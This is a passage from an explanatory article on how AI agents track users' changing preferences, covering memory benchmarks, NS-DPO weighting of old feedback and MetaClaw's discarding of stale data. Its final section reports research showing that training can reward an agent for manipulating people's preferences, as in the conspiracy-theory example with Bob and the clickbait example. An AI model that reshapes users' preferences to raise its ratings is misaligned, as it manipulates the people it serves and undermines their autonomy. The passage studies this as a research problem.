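| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| The right setting, supplied by the researchers | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

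Random choice would be right 45.2% of the time, so most of these agents learned almost nothing from four months of experience about how to treat their users. Only file memory clearly helped, by 9.6 points (95% interval 3.9 to 15.6).

The systems that search their memories had often stored the preference but didn't find it. In one case, a user objected to an unprompted reminder, and all four memories contained the objection. When the agent next had to decide whether to contact the user unprompted, only file memory supplied the objection, and the agents using the other three systems made the wrong choice. Across a larger sample, the three searching systems supplied a relevant preference in 7 of 334 tests, compared with 60 of 111 for file memory. The searching systems used the user's latest message as the query, which is usually about the task, so they found old tasks. A search for "how does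 this user like to be contacted?" might do better, but the benchmark used the standard set-up.

File memory has the opposite fault of applying preferences too widely. In 26.9% of the pairs where the right setting differs between work and private life, the agent used one context's setting in the other. One user asked the agent to handle private matters one at a time, and it recorded this as a general rule. The same user wanted related topics organised together at work, but with three of the four language models, the agent took them one at a time in every test.

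In the tests of context and change, most wrong choices matched what the same model did without memory. Models' habits also persisted after a right choice. For five difficult settings, including terse replies and hidden reasoning, agents that knew the right setting chose it 96% of the time, but only 59% of their replies scored at least 4 out of 5 for following it. One agent chose to hide its reasoning but then added a section headed "Why that day". Li, Chen and colleagues kept the same model throughout each history, but their results suggest that a firm that replaces its model will get different mistakes from the same notes.

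The results for particular preferences are uncertain because the study had only four users. The context scores are based on 18 pairs, and the change scores on 20 preferences. The researchers also chose some preferences themselves when the television scripts gave no evidence.

### Letting old feedback fade

An agent could avoid deciding whether each contradiction is a real change by gradually giving old feedback less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, added this to direct preference optimisation. In their method, NS-DPO, a comparison that someone made at step t has a weight of

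γ^(T−t−1)

at the present step T, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The newest comparison has a weight of 1, and each earlier step counts γ times as much as the one after it.

A low γ follows changes quickly, but it leaves the agent with little evidence and so makes it more sensitive to slips. Suppose one judgement arrives per step, there is a long history, and the preference suddenly reverses:

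| γ | Steps until the new evidence outweighs the old | Equally weighted judgements that would be as reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 19 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 39 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 199 |

If Dana gives one judgement a month, an agent with γ = 0.9 will keep making bookings that suit her old preference for seven months. With γ = 0.7, it will do so for two months, but two mistaken judgements in a row can then reverse its view of what she prefers.

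Son and colleagues split the error in the same way, into a part from limited data and a part from outdated data. They recommend γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), where B is the most that preferences could have moved in total and d is the number of features that describe an option. With B = 2, d = 8 and T = 100, this gives γ = 0.95. But the formula requires B in advance, and an agent is unlikely to know how much Dana's preferences will change. The guarantee also improves slowly, since halving the limit on regret takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times in standard results for fixed preferences.

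Son and colleagues trained Llama 2, a 2023 model, on preferences that they changed artificially. When the change came late and reversed most of the preferences, NS-DPO was up to about 20% more accurate than training that ignored dates. When nothing changed, it did as well as ordinary training. In a simpler test, a method that dropped all feedback older than a fixed age eventually reached similar accuracy. NS-DPO probably looks a little better in these results than it would in practice, because in one set of experiments the researchers calculated γ from the date of the change, which a firm wouldn't know.

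Age is also a poor guide to whether a note is out of date. Suppose an agent gives notes less weight as they get older. If Dana flies overnight to Tokyo once a year, her preference for an aisle seat on that flight will have lost weight each time she needs it. The rule about changeable tickets shouldn't lose any weight with age. In HorizonBench, giving the strongest model only the ten most recent turns of conversation cut its accuracy on changed preferences from 52.1% to 42.8%.

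Newer methods are meant to be more selective. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, describes the problem as deciding which values to preserve, update or activate in a particular context. It covers CPPO and COPR, which weigh old preferences against new ones, and LifeAlign, which can retrieve an old pattern when it becomes relevant again. Such retrieval would suit the Tokyo flight. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a reward model that infers someone's current preferences from a few examples in its input, without retraining. In the paper's theoretical analysis, people's choices alone are not enough for this, but they are enough when combined with how long people took to make them.

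None of these methods removes the trade-off that *ARF-RLHF* (2025) describes: a fixed scorer is stable but may fail once preferences shift, while one that keeps adapting may become unstable.

### Discarding data after the instructions change

Sometimes the operator knows exactly when old data went out of date. *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that changes both the written instructions and the weights of agents such as OpenClaw. When an agent fails several tasks, a language model analyzes the failures and adds instructions such as "always make a backup before modifying a file". These take effect immediately. Training the weights briefly interrupts the service, so the system waits until the user is asleep, away from the keyboard or in a meeting.

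Suppose the agent overwrites a file without a backup and gets a bad score, and MetaClaw then adds an instruction to make backups. Training on the old attempt would penalise the model for a fault that the instruction had already fixed. MetaClaw therefore labels every attempt with the version of the instructions used. Whenever the instructions change, it deletes all earlier attempts from the training queue, including successful ones. This keeps the data current, but an agent whose instructions change often could have trouble collecting enough examples to train on.

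Although the instructions in MetaClaw are the agent's own rather than a workplace's, a firm could use the same labels when it changes a fare rule. But MetaClaw as described only adds instructions, so after the firm raised its limit to £300, the agent might retrieve the old limit, the new one or both.

Xia and colleagues tested MetaClaw on 934 questions spread over 44 simulated workdays, with 30 days in one part of the test and 14 in the other. Some questions required the agent to edit files, and the edits had to be entirely correct. They ran the full system, with training, only on Kimi-K2.5, the weaker of the two models.

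| Model and method | Accuracy, 30 days | Files fully correct, 30 days | Accuracy, 14 days | Files fully correct, 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 41.1% | 14.7% | 44.9% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2 with added instructions | 44.0% | 17.1% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 alone | 21.4% | 2.0% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 with added instructions | 28.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 33.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 with instructions and training | 40.6% | 16.5% | 39.6% | 51.9% |

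Instructions alone helped Kimi-K2.5 follow simple rules about formats and file names, but it needed training to finish the harder file edits in the 30-day part. The experiment didn't include training without added instructions, or training that kept the old data, so it can't show how much the deletion rule contributed.

In the 30-day part, the full system reached nearly 80% accuracy around day 19, but by the last days all the versions had fallen to similarly low scores. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the tasks, which they designed to get harder each day. The untrained models declined too, which supports that explanation. But the full system also lost its lead, so what it had learned helped little with the hardest tasks. Repeating some of the first week's questions at the end would have shown whether it had forgotten anything.

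Almost none of the feedback in the MetaClaw experiment came from people. Automatic checkers marked the answers, the agent saw the result before the next question, and a model supplied the training scores. The researchers wrote the tasks and rules themselves. The results therefore provide little evidence about learning from a user who complains occasionally and sometimes changes her mind.

### When the agent changes the preference

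So far, Dana's preferences have changed for reasons outside the agent, but the agent can also change them. Suppose it keeps booking 06:40 flights because they are cheap, and after a year she is used to them and rates them highly. Her change of mind is real, and each method above would record it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that training can reward an agent for changing people's preferences. In one of its examples, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want them. He rates the first at −100, but seeing it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third. A system that maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

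Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives but not all. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust only later, so a system that plans one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

Sticking to a person's original wishes has its own problems. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his assistant could persuade him to try, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose evaluation should count:

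| Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores her earlier objections to being changed |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in her old preferences, or harm her later self as with Derek |
| That of the person she would have become without the agent | Gives up on helping her do better than that, and can still reward influence |
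| The person's at each moment, provided the agent doesn't alter how she changes | May leave the agent able to do almost nothing |
| The person's now, looking one step ahead | Allows quick manipulation and makes the agent less capable |
| That of one version of her, chosen by the designer | Someone has to justify the choice, and the agent may still change her |
| Every version of her, all of whom must find the agent at least as good as no agent | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

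A ban on all influence would be too strict, since people use tutors and therapists partly to change. The last answer in the table allows influence that every version of the person would accept. But Bob's two selves disagree so completely that it permits only inaction.

These arguments use small invented examples, so they don't show how often real agents change what people want. The comparison with "no agent" is also hard to make when someone has used an agent for years. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no single right answer, but point out that people help one another acceptably without one.

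An AI travel agent can take the modest precaution of keeping a history. If it replaces Dana's note about early flights, it can save the old note with its date and a record of what it had been booking until then. Dana can then see that it booked 06:40 departures for a year before she changed her mind, and decide whether she wants the old preference back.
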